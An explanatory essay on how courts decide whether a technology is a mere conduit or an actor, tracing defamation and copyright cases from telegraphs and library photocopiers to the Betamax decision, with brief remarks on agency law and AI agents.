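# Conduit or Actor: Legal Fights over Who Acts When a Technology Does Something, from the Photocopier to AI Agents

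## What does it mean to call a technology a conduit or an actor?

Under the common law, the judge-made rules that the United States inherited from England, people and companies are legally responsible for what they do themselves, and for what others do only in special circumstances. A court hearing a claim for harm therefore starts with attribution, which means deciding who acted before asking whether the act was wrongful. This is easy with a punch or a broken promise, but hard when a person uses a company's machine and a third party is harmed.

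In *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co* (1974), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, a set of recorded accusations could be attributed to a person, a company or a machine. In 1969 Donald Jackson used his weekly broadcast on a Buffalo radio station to urge listeners to dial two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop in charge of 65 churches, of fathering children by women and girls in the church. Jackson made the accusations. The telephone company leased him the playback equipment and kept the line open after Anderson complained. The equipment played the recording automatically whenever someone called, with no person operating it.

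A court that attributes the recording to Jackson alone treats the company as a conduit, a technology or company that only transmits or carries out what someone else has decided. A court that attributes the recording to the company treats the company as an actor, the one that performed the act. Courts and legislatures nearly always reserve the role of actor for people and companies, though they occasionally assign it to a machine by legal fiction.

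Asking whether a technology is a conduit or an actor can raise two separate questions. The first is whether the company acted through its machine, as a newspaper acts through its presses. A court can say yes without supposing that the press did anything in its own right, and most of the fights over copying, publishing and ranking are of this kind. The second is whether the machine itself counts as the one who acted. Self-driving cars raise this question in part, because traffic laws put duties on a "driver" and there may be no person driving. Air Canada also raised it when a customer sued over a discount that the airline's chatbot had wrongly promised. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) recounts that the airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Many lawyers distrust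 this argument because a company can use it, as Air Canada tried to, to claim that the machine acted and the company did not. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) holds that AI programs are never the responsible actors and that the real question is which people or organizations should answer for their use.

### Forms of liability

Someone who commits a wrongful act is directly liable for it. Secondary liability is liability for another person's wrongful act, and copyright law has several kinds. Contributory liability, as courts long understood it, falls on a party that knowingly makes a material contribution to the infringement. Vicarious liability falls on a party that profits from the infringement and had the power to stop it. Inducement liability falls on a party that distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe,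 as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps. The Supreme Court stated the inducement rule in its 2005 *Grokster* decision, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Secondary Liability and TPMs*.

CALI's *Indirect Infringement*, a casebook chapter, explains that all of these forms of indirect liability require a direct infringer. A defendant can be liable under one form but not another. In one of the chapter's examples, a court found the owner of a department store vicariously liable for counterfeit goods that a concessionaire sold there, although the owner knew nothing of the sales and so could not have been liable for contributory infringement.

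Contributory liability has recently narrowed. In *Cox v. Sony*, music companies sued an internet provider over its subscribers' file-sharing. In March 2026, the Supreme Court majority limited contributory liability to a party that intends infringement, either by inducing it or by selling a service tailored to it, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the majority as seemingly rejecting the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, which Justice Sotomayor's concurrence would have kept. As secondary liability narrows, plaintiffs have more need to show that the company itself did the copying, so the question of who acted matters more.

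(One warning about vocabulary. Chiang (2022), in *The Conduit Theory of Secondary Liability in Patent and Copyright Law*, calls a company a conduit when rights owners can cheaply collect royalties through it from a crowd of users, and for Chiang that is a reason to hold the company liable. In most legal writing a conduit is a party that escapes.)

Defamation law concerns false statements that damage a reputation, and "publishing" one means communicating it to anyone other than its victim. *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Co* (Mirmira, 2000) describes how the common law traditionally graded those who spread such statements by their discretion over the content. A newspaper, as publisher, was liable for a libel regardless of fault. A bookstore or library, as distributor, was liable only if it knew or should have known what it was handing out. A common carrier, such as a telegraph or telephone company,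 was liable only if it knew that the sender lacked a privilege, a legally recognized justification for sending the message. The Supreme Court has since limited newspapers' liability. Public officials must now prove that a newspaper knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and private plaintiffs must prove at least negligence.

In agency law, one person's act can count as another's. A principal authorizes an agent to act on their behalf and under their control, the agent agrees, and the principal is then answerable to outsiders for what the agent does within that authority. The authority can extend beyond the literal instruction. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a $150 overnight courier over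 a $75 one. Because a reasonable assistant would have thought the choice was permitted, it very likely falls within the authority, and the boss has to pay. The rule also protects outsiders. Without it, a principal could keep the profitable contracts that agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. *Respondeat superior* applies the same idea to injuries, making employers liable for wrongs that employees commit on the job.

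Product liability mostly doesn't depend on who acted. A maker or seller is liable for harm caused by a defect in a product's manufacture or design, or by inadequate instructions or warnings. A court can find such a defect without deciding that the maker performed the harmful act, and the user who did perform it may also be liable.

### Three meanings of "agent"

In everyday speech, an agent is anyone who handles business for somebody else, such as a travel agent, or more loosely anything that produces an effect, such as a cleaning agent. The legal sense is narrower. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, or one of loyalty, that arises when one person shows that they agree to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Computer scientists use the word differently. In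 the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a rational agent selects the action that should do best on a given performance measure, based on what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge. Today's "AI agents", software that chooses and carries out several steps toward a goal a person has set, take their name from that usage.

The computing definition of an agent does not require loyalty or consent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies consent as the difference, because a human agent agrees to the principal's control and software does not. Desai and Riedl add that agents in computing are tools that enlarge a user's capacity, whereas agency in law extends the principal's legal personality. According to the Restatement's official comment, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent at common law. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus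 for that view, with some dissent. One scholar Kolt quotes would treat a computer like a human agent when a principal uses it the same way, while another thinks the resulting relationship would be unrecognizable as agency. Kolt suggests that these views might lie on a continuum, with the case for agency law growing stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Either way, calling a product an agent does not determine who is legally responsible for what it does.

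### Telegraph, telephone and email

The modern idea of a conduit developed in suits against companies that carried other people's messages. On September 30, 1936, an unidentified person brought a 1,461-word telegram to a Western Union office in Boston, addressed to Father Charles Coughlin, a political priest in Michigan. It contained obviously defamatory statements about Thomas O'Brien, who was running for both the Senate and the vice-presidency. Western Union's operators relayed it by teletypewriter, and an employee delivered it. O'Brien sued the company and lost before a jury, then lost again in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston (*O'Brien v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, 1940).

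Western Union relied mainly on a privilege to transmit, and Judge Calvert Magruder's opinion rests on practical grounds. Federal law forbade the company to discriminate unreasonably among its customers, and whatever duty it had to accept defamatory messages was implicit in that ban. Its Boston offices handled 72,626 messages on the day in question. A clerk vetting each one would have to judge whether the words were defamatory and, if so, whether the sender still had a right to send them. State courts disagreed on the second question, and California's highest court had recently overruled itself on it. Referring suspect telegrams to lawyers at a central office would delay them and might show the libel to more people than ordinary delivery would. The First Circuit left room for liability only in the rare case where the transmitting employee happened to know that the message was spurious or that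 the sender was acting in bad faith to damage someone's reputation.

These reasons explain why carriers that must take every message were not liable for the content. Such a carrier doesn't choose which messages to send, so a court can't blame it for its choice, and the sender can sue if it refuses or delays a message. But these reasons fit the Buffalo case badly, because Anderson was complaining about one subscriber, not asking the telephone company to screen millions of calls. He had gone to the local office, where the person in charge dialed the number and listened. He had also shown the area manager a letter from the county's social services department, which had no record of him as a putative father. The recordings continued, with new allegations. New York's intermediate appeals court concluded that the company had recklessly disregarded the truth and should at least have contacted Jackson.

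In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.*, the state's highest court reversed the lower court and adopted the opinion of a dissenting judge there, Witmer, who argued that the company had not published anything. A telegram passes from the sender to one employee, then to another, and then to the addressee, so the company's own people communicate the words, whereas a telephone caller reaches the listener directly. Witmer compared supplying the line to leasing an amplifier to someone who makes a defamatory speech, where the lessor is not liable even if it knows what the customer is saying. He added that even if the company had published the recording, it would still have a carrier's privilege. The ten policies he cited for that privilege included the subscriber's claim to a hearing before losing telephone service and Anderson's freedom to sue Jackson.

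Two of the high court's judges, in a concurrence by Judge Gabrielli, would have decided the case solely on the ground that the telephone company had not published the libel. Gabrielli wrote that nobody would hold IBM liable for a libel typed on a leased typewriter, or Xerox for one copied on a leased photocopier, even if the company had notice. He added that the telephone company had an even stronger case because it was a public utility with a duty to serve everyone. IBM and Xerox had no such duty, so the comparison does not depend on it. A company that leases out a photocopier is excused because it had no direct hand in the libel.

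The distinction between telegraph and telephone has a strange consequence. Western Union was a publisher that needed a privilege because its clerks handled messages, though they normally just counted the words. The telephone company was not a publisher of the accusations against Anderson, even though one of its managers had listened to them. Automatic equipment had replaced the clerk, which moved the company further from the act of publishing.

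Twenty-five years later the same court extended the reasoning to a business with no evident duty to carry anything. In 1994 an impostor opened accounts with Prodigy, an early online service, under the name of Alexander Lunney, a teenage Boy Scout. The impostor sent a threatening email to a scoutmaster and posted two vulgar messages on a bulletin board. Prodigy's membership agreements gave it broad discretion to screen bulletin-board posts, and it closed the accounts once it found them. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals nevertheless likened email to a telephone call and called the provider "merely a conduit". As a second ground it granted Prodigy the carriers' privilege, because making providers screen millions of emails or face liability would not serve the public. The court was more cautious about bulletin boards, whose operators can see and sometimes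 edit posts. It held that Prodigy was not the publisher of these two messages but declined to say when an operator might be one. It also did not rule on the 1996 federal statute that now protects most websites.

"Conduit" in these opinions is partly a description of a machine and partly a conclusion about responsibility. The description alone doesn't settle who is responsible, since telegraph wires carry words as passively as telephone wires do. The judges also had to decide who had taken part, who could realistically have checked the message, and how requiring the company to check would affect everyone else's messages. In 1995 a New York trial court held that Prodigy was the publisher of a bulletin-board post because the company advertised that it controlled content and did exercise that control.

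Calling a technology a conduit can also leave the person harmed without redress. Mirmira objects that Lunney had none because Prodigy kept inadequate records of its users, and that providers who face no liability have little reason to keep better ones. Anderson knew whom to sue, but Lunney dropped his claim against the impostor, whom he never identified, and O'Brien's telegram came from a stranger at a counter.

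## Who makes the copy when someone uses a photocopier?

In Judge Gabrielli's example, Xerox had leased out the photocopier and was nowhere near it. A library is much closer to the copying. It buys the books, puts a machine near the shelves and sometimes has its own staff make the copies. Copyright law also gives authors and publishers a right over copying itself, so a photocopy can infringe even if only one person reads it. When authors and publishers sued libraries, judges in the United States, Australia and Canada disagreed about who was responsible for the copies.

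### The federal medical libraries

Williams & Wilkins, a publisher of medical journals, sued the US government in 1968 over photocopying at two federal libraries in Bethesda, Maryland. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) library served an agency with over 12,000 employees and subscribed to two copies of each of the four journals in the suit. Researchers could request a photocopy of an article and keep it. Four employees ran the machines, and in 1970 they filled 85,744 requests, about 930,000 pages. The National Library of Medicine served outside libraries through "interlibrary loans". For journal articles, the loan was usually a photocopy that nobody had to return, and the library sent out about 120,000 such photocopies in 1968.

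The government admitted that library staff had copied the eight articles in dispute. Among other defenses, it argued that the libraries acted as the researchers' agents and so shared the researchers' freedom to copy an article for personal use. In *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973), four of the seven judges on the U.S. Court of Claims ruled for the government without fully accepting that argument. Judge Davis, writing for the majority, pointed out that scholars had long copied articles by hand or had a secretary type them, and that almost nobody considered this infringement. He also compared the two libraries' copying services to the machines the Library of Congress kept for readers to use themselves. The main difference was that the medical libraries also served people who couldn't easily come to the building.

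The majority decided the case on fair use, which excuses some copying after a court weighs its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the owner's market. Neither library made a profit, and the researchers needed the articles for their work. The staff normally limited each request to one copy of one article of no more than about 50 pages. Subscriptions to the four journals had grown between 1958 and 1969, and the publisher had no study of lost sales. Davis thought that researchers without photocopies would take notes, wait for the library's copy or do without, so a ban would hurt medicine and would not increase the publisher's income. The court could declare the copying lawful or unlawful, but it had no power to set up a royalty scheme. Until Congress acted, the majority preferred to resolve the doubt in favor of science.

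Chief Judge Cowen, dissenting, called the agency argument "far-fetched". The libraries had set up the service on their own initiative, without any agreement with the readers, and they decided whether to lend a journal or copy it. The National Library of Medicine generally didn't know who the readers it was supposedly acting for were. Cowen was right about agency law, but the majority didn't need the agency argument to reach its result, because fair use doesn't depend on agency.

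Cowen also rejected the fair use argument itself. He thought the limit of one copy per request meant little, because the staff would copy the same article again and again, sometimes for the same person on consecutive days. Giving ten copies to one reader to hand out harmed the publisher as much as giving one copy to each of ten readers. The publisher wanted a royalty, not an end to the copying. The National Library of Medicine monitored its copying of the publisher's articles for 90 days in 1967 and found that it would have owed between $250 and $300 in royalties. In a separate dissent, a passage of which appears in The Laboratorium's *Which Would Mean the Libraries Are the Slaveholders?* (2011), Judge Nichols found it hard to call a use fair when the user benefited so much and refused to pay anything beyond the price of two subscriptions.

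The majority had limited its ruling to these two libraries and their practices, and the U.S. Department of Justice later concluded that the ruling did not make all government photocopying fair use. With Justice Blackmun not taking part, the U.S. Supreme Court split evenly and affirmed the ruling in a single sentence in *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1975). A tie leaves the lower court's judgment standing but sets no precedent for other courts, so American libraries still had no national rule.

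Congress addressed library copying in section 108 of the Copyright Act of 1976, which allowed library staff to copy a single article for a reader's private study, but not to copy systematically. Section 108(f) covers machines that readers operate themselves. Under it, nothing in section 108 makes a library or its employees liable for the "unsupervised use" of copying equipment on the premises, provided that the equipment displays a notice that making a copy may be subject to copyright law. A reader who copies more than fair use allows remains liable, so Congress in effect treated the reader as the actor and the library as a conduit.

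### A story from the open shelves

An Australian court also had to decide how far a library was responsible for copies that readers made themselves on its machines. The case was a staged test, apparently backed by the Australian Copyright Council, which represents copyright owners. On September 28, 1973, Paul Brennan, a graduate of the University of New South Wales, took Frank Moorhouse's story collection *The Americans, Baby* from the shelves of the university's library and photocopied one story twice on a coin-operated machine. Moorhouse learned about it afterward and agreed to sue the university.

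The High Court of Australia decided *University of New South Wales v. Moorhouse* in August 1975. Justice Gibbs thought it "impossible" to hold that the university had done the photocopying, because Brennan was not its servant or agent. But under the Australian statute, a person also infringes by authorizing someone else's infringing copy. Authorization covers much of what secondary liability covers in the United States. The judges took "authorize" to mean "sanction, approve, countenance", a dictionary definition from older cases.

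Gibbs set out a test with three parts. A person authorizes infringement by

- having control of the means of infringing, such as a photocopier,
- making it available to others while knowing, or having reason to suspect, that they are likely to infringe with it, and
- failing to take reasonable steps to limit it to lawful uses.

The university controlled both the books and the machines. It also had reason to suspect infringement, because the Copyright Council had complained about copying in universities. The university's vice-chancellor had replied that "most photocopying" in university libraries was within the law, from which Gibbs inferred that some was not.

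Gibbs found the university's precautions inadequate, even when taken together. Its library guides didn't reach every user. Attendants were supposed to watch the machines, but a student who had been there about three years had only ever seen them doing maintenance. The worst failure was the notice on each machine, which reproduced section 49 of the Copyright Act. That section covers copies that librarians make for readers, not copies that readers make for themselves.

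Justice Jacobs, with whom the third judge agreed, took a stricter view. By putting books and copiers together without any effective restriction, the university had invited users to copy whatever they liked, and it had therefore authorized whatever copying they did in response. On this view, it didn't matter whether the university suspected infringement or made money from the machines. Knowledge would matter only if the university restricted its invitation and then let users ignore the restriction. Even if a university may assume its users will obey the law, Jacobs reasoned, that assumption would not narrow the invitation.

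Moorhouse won very little. The court declared that the university had authorized Brennan's copying, but it struck out the trial judge's wider declaration because nobody had proved any other infringement of the book, which had been borrowed three times in about twenty months. According to *University of NSW v Moorhouse* (2014), a note by the Sydney law firm Legal Helpdesk Lawyers, an amendment to the Copyright Act later protected libraries that display the relevant provisions near the machine. Australia therefore ended up with a rule much like the American one, although the court had counted weak supervision against the university, while section 108(f) protects a library whose machines nobody supervises.

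### The notice in Toronto

The Law Society of Upper Canada, which regulates lawyers in Ontario, ran the Great Library in Toronto. Since the mid-1980s it had posted a sign above each self-service copier, warning that some copying might infringe copyright and disclaiming the library's responsibility for users' infringing copies. Legal publishers sued in 1993. The Federal Court of Appeal, relying in part on *Moorhouse*, held that the Law Society had implicitly approved infringement by posting this disclaimer when it should have controlled the copying.

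The Supreme Court of Canada's *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004) reversed that ruling. Chief Justice McLachlin started from the same definition of "authorize" as the Australian judges, but read "countenance" in its strongest sense, closer to approving something than to merely tolerating it. A person does not authorize infringement just by letting others use equipment that could be used to infringe. Courts should presume that the permission covers only lawful uses, unless the person has a certain relationship with the infringers or a certain degree of control over them. Jacobs had considered this presumption and set it aside. McLachlin preferred it on policy grounds, reasoning that the *Moorhouse* approach tilted copyright too far toward owners and interfered with proper uses that benefit society.

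The publishers had no evidence that anyone had used the Toronto machines to infringe, and McLachlin thought it equally plausible that patrons had copied lawfully. She did not treat the sign as an admission, since a body that regulates lawyers would naturally remind them of copyright law. She added that proof of infringement would not have changed the result, because the Law Society was not the patrons' employer and did not control what they copied, why they copied it or the machines themselves. Her point about the machines is doubtful, since the Law Society maintained them and could have removed them. Gibbs had concluded in a similar case in Sydney that the university had the power to control both the books and the copiers. The two courts differed over how far an institution must go to prevent misuse of its equipment.

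The Great Library also had staff who made copies for lawyers, judges and students on request, much as the libraries in Bethesda did. McLachlin upheld this service under fair dealing, the Canadian counterpart of fair use, which covers research and private study. She reasoned that fetching and copying documents is not itself research but is part of the research process, because lawyers can't do their research without it. The Law Society could rely on its general practice and did not have to prove how each patron used the copies. Its written policy allowed single copies for stated purposes, and librarians reviewed requests for more than about 5 percent of a book. The Law Society charged a fee meant only to cover costs.

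### Copy shops and their customers' defenses

Publishers did better against businesses. In the 1980s the copy shop chain Kinko's sold "coursepacks", bound collections of readings that university teachers had chosen for their classes. Publishers sued over excerpts from twelve books. In *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991), a federal trial court in New York accepted that the students' use of the coursepacks was educational but treated Kinko's own use as commercial. It rejected Kinko's fair use defense and awarded the publishers $510,000 in damages.

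James Smith, who owned Michigan Document Services in Ann Arbor, thought that decision was wrong and kept making coursepacks without permission. Professors at the University of Michigan picked the readings, and the shop copied and bound them and sold them to students. Three publishers sued and won in the trial court. NINCH's *Fair Use*, a summary by a coalition of cultural organizations, reports that a three-judge appeals panel ruled for the shop in February 1996, but that the full court voted in April to rehear the case, which set aside the panel's decision.

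In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the full Sixth Circuit ruled for the publishers. The shop argued that students could lawfully have made the copies themselves, so it could make them on the students' behalf. The majority doubted that the students' copying would have been lawful but did not decide the question. It reasoned that a business copying for money could not "stand in the shoes" of customers who copied for study. It also found that the shop's unlicensed copies cost the publishers income, because the publishers sold permissions for this kind of copying and most competing shops in Ann Arbor paid for them.

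Judge Ryan, dissenting, described the shop's copying as "merely an aspect of the professors' and students' classroom use". This argument has force. Students who took turns at a coin-operated machine would have gone home with the same pages, and the publishers would have received no more. A student who pays someone else to do the copying has the same purpose as one who does it alone. But Ryan's approach would have let a company build a business on supplying other people's books without paying for them, as long as each customer had a good reason to want a copy.

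### Choice, button and profit

In all of these disputes a reader or a teacher chose the work, but that choice was not enough to make the operator a conduit. McLachlin counted it in the Law Society's favor, but it did not help Michigan Document Services, which had no more say over the reading lists than the Great Library had over its patrons' research.

Who ran the photocopier determined the question a court had to answer. If readers ran it, they made the copies, and the owner could be liable only for its part in what they did. Courts and legislatures then argued about how much the owner should do to discourage infringement. If the staff ran it, the institution or business had made the copies itself and needed a defense. It could still win, as the medical libraries and the Great Library did, even though their staff made copies all day.

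Among operators whose own staff did the copying, the nonprofit libraries won and the commercial copy shops lost. Only the libraries could rely on their readers' purposes. The cases also differed in whether licenses were available. The Court of Claims had doubted that Williams & Wilkins had a workable licensing system, whereas the publishers in Ann Arbor were already selling the permissions that Smith refused to buy. The University of New South Wales was not protected by the fact that its machines were not meant to make money.

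None of these courts had to consider a business that let customers run the machine themselves and earned money from every copy. The makers of home video recorders came close, since they profited from selling machines that other people used to copy. Later, companies whose computers copied automatically at a customer's command compared themselves to the owner of a self-service photocopier, while copyright owners compared them to a copy shop.

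## Why was the maker of the VCR not liable for home taping?

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a videocassette recorder (VCR) with its own television tuner. Unlike a library or copy shop, which owns the machines its customers copy on, Sony sold its machines through retailers, and buyers recorded whatever was on the air at home. The studios, which held the copyright in some of those programs, argued that viewers who taped them were infringing and that Sony was liable for supplying the means. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by one vote in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), and the rule from that case still protects companies that sell copying equipment.

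### A suit that left viewers alone

The studios sued Sony, its American subsidiary, four retailers and an advertising agency. They asked for damages, Sony's profits and an order either stopping sales or requiring machines that could not record the studios' programs. They sought nothing from viewers. One Betamax owner, William Griffiths, was nominally a defendant, but he was a client of the studios' law firm. He owned about 100 tapes and had given up on building a library because it cost too much. He testified that he would have erased the Universal programs he recorded if the studios' lawyers had not asked him to keep them.

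The studios and Sony each surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978, and both surveys found that most people used the machine mainly for "time-shifting", or recording a program to watch once later and then erase. In the studios' survey, 75.4 percent of owners recorded for this purpose at least half the time. In Sony's, 96 percent had recorded programs they would otherwise have missed, 81.9 percent watched at least as much ordinary television as before, and 83.2 percent said their moviegoing had not changed.

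The same surveys also helped the studios. The average owner had between 25 and 32 tapes, and more than 40 percent of the owners in Sony's survey planned to watch their recordings more than once. About a quarter fast-forwarded through commercials. Reese (2005), in *The Problems of Judging Young Technologies*, notes that most models on sale at the time of the trial had no remote control, which may explain why more owners didn't skip them. Because the surveys described early buyers of an awkward machine, they were weak evidence of what would happen once most households had one.

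Sony also called witnesses who did not object to home taping of their programs, including representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey and the head of an association of religious broadcasters. The manager of Channel 58, an educational station in Los Angeles, produced a guide to 107 programs, of which 62 allowed some home taping and 21 allowed it without restriction. Fred Rogers, whose children's program reached more than three million families a day, thought taping was a real service to families because some stations broadcast the show when children couldn't watch.

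### Two courts, opposite answers

After a five-week trial, the federal trial court ruled for Sony in 1979. It held that noncommercial home taping of free broadcasts was fair use, and that Sony would not have been liable even if the taping had been infringement. Sony had no direct involvement with the people who taped. The court compared the Betamax to a typewriter, a camera and a photocopier, all of which technically contribute to infringement. It thought that holding the makers of such goods liable would hamper commerce. Five years earlier, Judge Gabrielli had used two of the same machines to explain why a telephone company does not publish its subscribers' libels.

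The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed in 1981 but left all of the trial court's factual findings in place. In its view, fair use required a "productive" use, and watching a copy for entertainment was not one. It also rejected the comparison with photocopiers, because Sony sold the Betamax mainly for recording television and nearly all television was under copyright. It suggested that the trial court might let sales continue in return for a royalty. Sony would then have collected payments from viewers whom the studios could not practically pursue one by one. Chiang favors giving companies that role, but only where liability would do no more than trivial harm to lawful users, a condition that is hard to meet for a machine with substantial lawful uses.

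### Why selling the machine was not enough

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the studios accused Sony of contributory infringement and no longer relied on a claim that Sony itself had made the copies. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, observed that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, though courts had long imposed such liability where it seemed just. The Court had to decide whether selling a machine was sufficient reason to impose it.

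The studios relied most on *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), which held a film producer liable for selling an unauthorized film of *Ben Hur* that other people then exhibited. They took the case to mean that supplying and advertising the means of infringement was enough for liability. Stevens answered that the producer in *Kalem* had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony supplied a machine without any programs, and the studios themselves sent their programs into people's homes.

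In other precedents, courts had held dance halls liable for infringement by the bands they hired, and a department store liable for the counterfeit records its concessionaire sold, because the defendant had a continuing relationship with the infringer and could supervise the infringing activity. They had usually excused landlords who only collected a fixed rent. On the trial record, the only contact between Sony and a Betamax user "occurred at the moment of sale". Sony could not supervise what people taped afterward, and the trial court had found no evidence that Sony's advertising influenced any of the copying at issue.

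The remaining argument was that Sony knew, in a general way, that some customers would infringe. No copyright precedent imposed liability on that basis, so Stevens turned to patent law, where Congress had set out the rules in more detail. Under the patent statute, a company that sells a component is liable for a buyer's infringement if it knows that the component is especially made for infringing, but not if the component is a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". For example, a person can use dry ice in a patented refrigeration system without permission, but dry ice also has many other uses. If its seller were liable, the owner of the refrigeration patent would in effect control the trade in dry ice, which the patent doesn't cover.

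Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' claim. Their copyrights covered films and television programs, but a victory would have given them power over the sale of recorders. He therefore adopted the staple article rule for copyright. Under this rule, selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use the product for legitimate purposes. Even wide legitimate use is not required, since the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

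Stevens reasoned that the Betamax passed this test because time-shifting was lawful for two separate reasons. One was that the owners of many programs welcomed taping, and the studios' combined share of television programming was well below 10 percent. The other owners' permission would have been irrelevant if a studio had sued someone for copying its own program, but it mattered in a suit against the seller of the equipment because the remedy would affect everyone's programs.

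The other reason was fair use, which excused even the taping that the studios opposed. Time-shifting was private and noncommercial, and viewers had already been invited to watch the whole program for free. For noncommercial uses, Stevens required the copyright owner to prove "some meaningful likelihood of future harm". The studios admitted that they had suffered no actual harm, and their experts conceded that time-shifting alone would do little damage. The studios had predicted lower ratings, but the ratings company Nielsen could already count homes that were recording. The trial court thought that larger audiences for a first broadcast might even raise the price of reruns.

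Stevens did not decide whether it was lawful to keep a library of tapes, because one substantial lawful use of the VCR was enough to protect its maker from liability.

### Blackmun's case for the studios

Justice Blackmun's dissent, which Justices Marshall, Powell and Rehnquist joined, began with the words of the Copyright Act. The act gives owners the exclusive right to make copies, and according to the committee reports, even one copy counts. Congress knew how to excuse private behavior. It limited the right to perform a work to public performances, so a family watching television does not infringe, but it put no such limit on copying. The exemption for libraries with self-service photocopiers suggested to Blackmun that Congress expected people who facilitate copying to be liable unless it excused them.

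Blackmun thought that fair use existed mainly to help people create. In his view, a scholar who can't afford to quote earlier work produces nothing, and the public loses as well. A viewer who misses a program is the only one who loses, and has no claim to a subsidy from the program's owner. Blackmun accepted that a trivial private use could be fair, such as copying an old newspaper clipping for a friend, but he did not consider taping by millions of households trivial.

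His best argument concerned the market. The VCR had created a new group of customers, people who wanted to watch programs when they chose. They were willing to pay for this, since they were buying recorders and tapes, but the money was all going to Sony instead of the people who made the programs. On this view the studios didn't need to show that they were worse off than before, because they had lost the chance to sell something people valued.

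This argument may prove too much, because any unpaid use can look like a lost sale if the court first assumes that the owner is entitled to charge for it, which was the point in dispute. Nobody was selling viewers permission to tape in 1978, whereas the publishers who later won their case against Michigan Document Services were already selling permissions. The argument is still hard to dismiss, because there can be no evidence of sales in a market that has had no chance to develop.

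Blackmun also thought the majority's test was far too easy to pass, since almost any manufacturer could find some lawful use of which its copier was "capable". He would have asked how people actually used the product. The maker would not be liable if a significant portion of the use was lawful, but it would be if nearly all of the use was infringing, because it was then profiting from infringement. The trial court had made no finding on the proportions, so he would have sent the case back. He also doubted the majority's evidence of lawful use. It was unclear whether the sports leagues owned the copyright in their broadcasts, sports made up only 7.3 percent of recording, and nobody had shown that any viewer taped Fred Rogers.

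Finally, Blackmun accused the majority of letting its worry about the remedy decide liability. He argued that a court could hold Sony liable without taking the Betamax off the market. The court could order a royalty, or Sony might build recorders that responded to a signal blocking the taping of particular programs. He was right that these options existed, but a royalty on every machine would also have charged people who taped only programs whose owners did not mind, and a court has no obvious way to divide the money among thousands of owners who are not in the lawsuit.

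### How the majority changed

Blackmun was at first writing for the Court. Justice Marshall's papers show that most of the justices, including Justice O'Connor, appeared to favor upholding the Ninth Circuit after the first argument in January 1983, according to Project DISCO, a technology policy website. O'Connor then had difficulty with Blackmun's draft and began working with Stevens, who had been preparing a dissent. The justices heard the case again in October. When they announced the decision in January 1984, Stevens wrote for a majority of five that included O'Connor, and Blackmun wrote the dissent.

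Patry (2005), a copyright scholar, puts the lost majority at six to three and partly blames Blackmun for losing it. He thinks it was fragile but could have been kept, and that Stevens outmaneuvered Blackmun, who tended to hold to a position once he had taken it. According to Project DISCO's *The Stevens Papers*, Stevens's own papers, open since May 2023, contain nothing more about his part in the case.

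The Supreme Court heard argument twice on the same trial evidence, so the shift took place among the justices. If the published dissent is a fair guide to the draft, the Court came within a vote or two of ruling that home taping was infringement in the United States. Such a ruling would have led to a second trial over how much taping was lawful, and Sony might have had to pay a royalty.

### The royalty campaign in Congress

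The studios and the manufacturers were also lobbying Congress. In 1982 a House subcommittee held hearings on six bills about home recording. Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, told the subcommittee that the VCR was to film producers and the public "what the Boston strangler is to the woman alone". Yen (2005), in *Sony, Tort Doctrines, and the Puzzle of Peer-to-Peer*, calls this the most colorful statement of the industry's fears.

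Despite the language, the film industry was asking Congress to legalize home taping in exchange for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes, not to ban it. Manufacturers and importers would pay the royalty, and copyright owners would share it. Other proposals before Congress would have legalized home taping without a royalty. The royalty had precedents in Austria and West Germany, whose laws Blackmun's dissent cites. Manufacturers opposed the royalty, and Congress passed neither version.

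In a memorandum submitted for the hearings, the law professor Laurence Tribe compared home taping to jewel theft, which does not become harmless just because the thief wears the jewels instead of selling them. Blackmun repeated the comparison with approval in his Supreme Court opinion. Stevens replied in his own opinion that a jewel thief leaves the owner without the jewels, whereas a viewer who tapes a program and watches it once takes no more than a viewer who watches it live.

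Congress did adopt a levy eight years after the decision, but on digital audio recorders and blank media rather than VCRs. The recorders could make perfect copies of music, and the record industry feared that each copy would serve as the master for many more. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 requires makers and importers to pay 2 percent of the price at which they first sell each recorder, normally between $1 and $8, and 3 percent of the price of blank digital media. Record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers share the money. The recorders must also contain a system that blocks copies of copies. In return, the act bars infringement suits over the sale of these recorders or older analog ones, and over consumers' noncommercial use of them to record music.

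The 1992 act shows that a royalty like Blackmun's could work, at least where Congress designed it and a few well-organized groups could agree on how to divide the money. It also shows that a levy on one kind of machine can miss copying done on others. The act covers devices whose recording function is designed or marketed primarily for private digital audio copying, which excluded the ordinary computers on which people soon began copying music.

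### What home video earned

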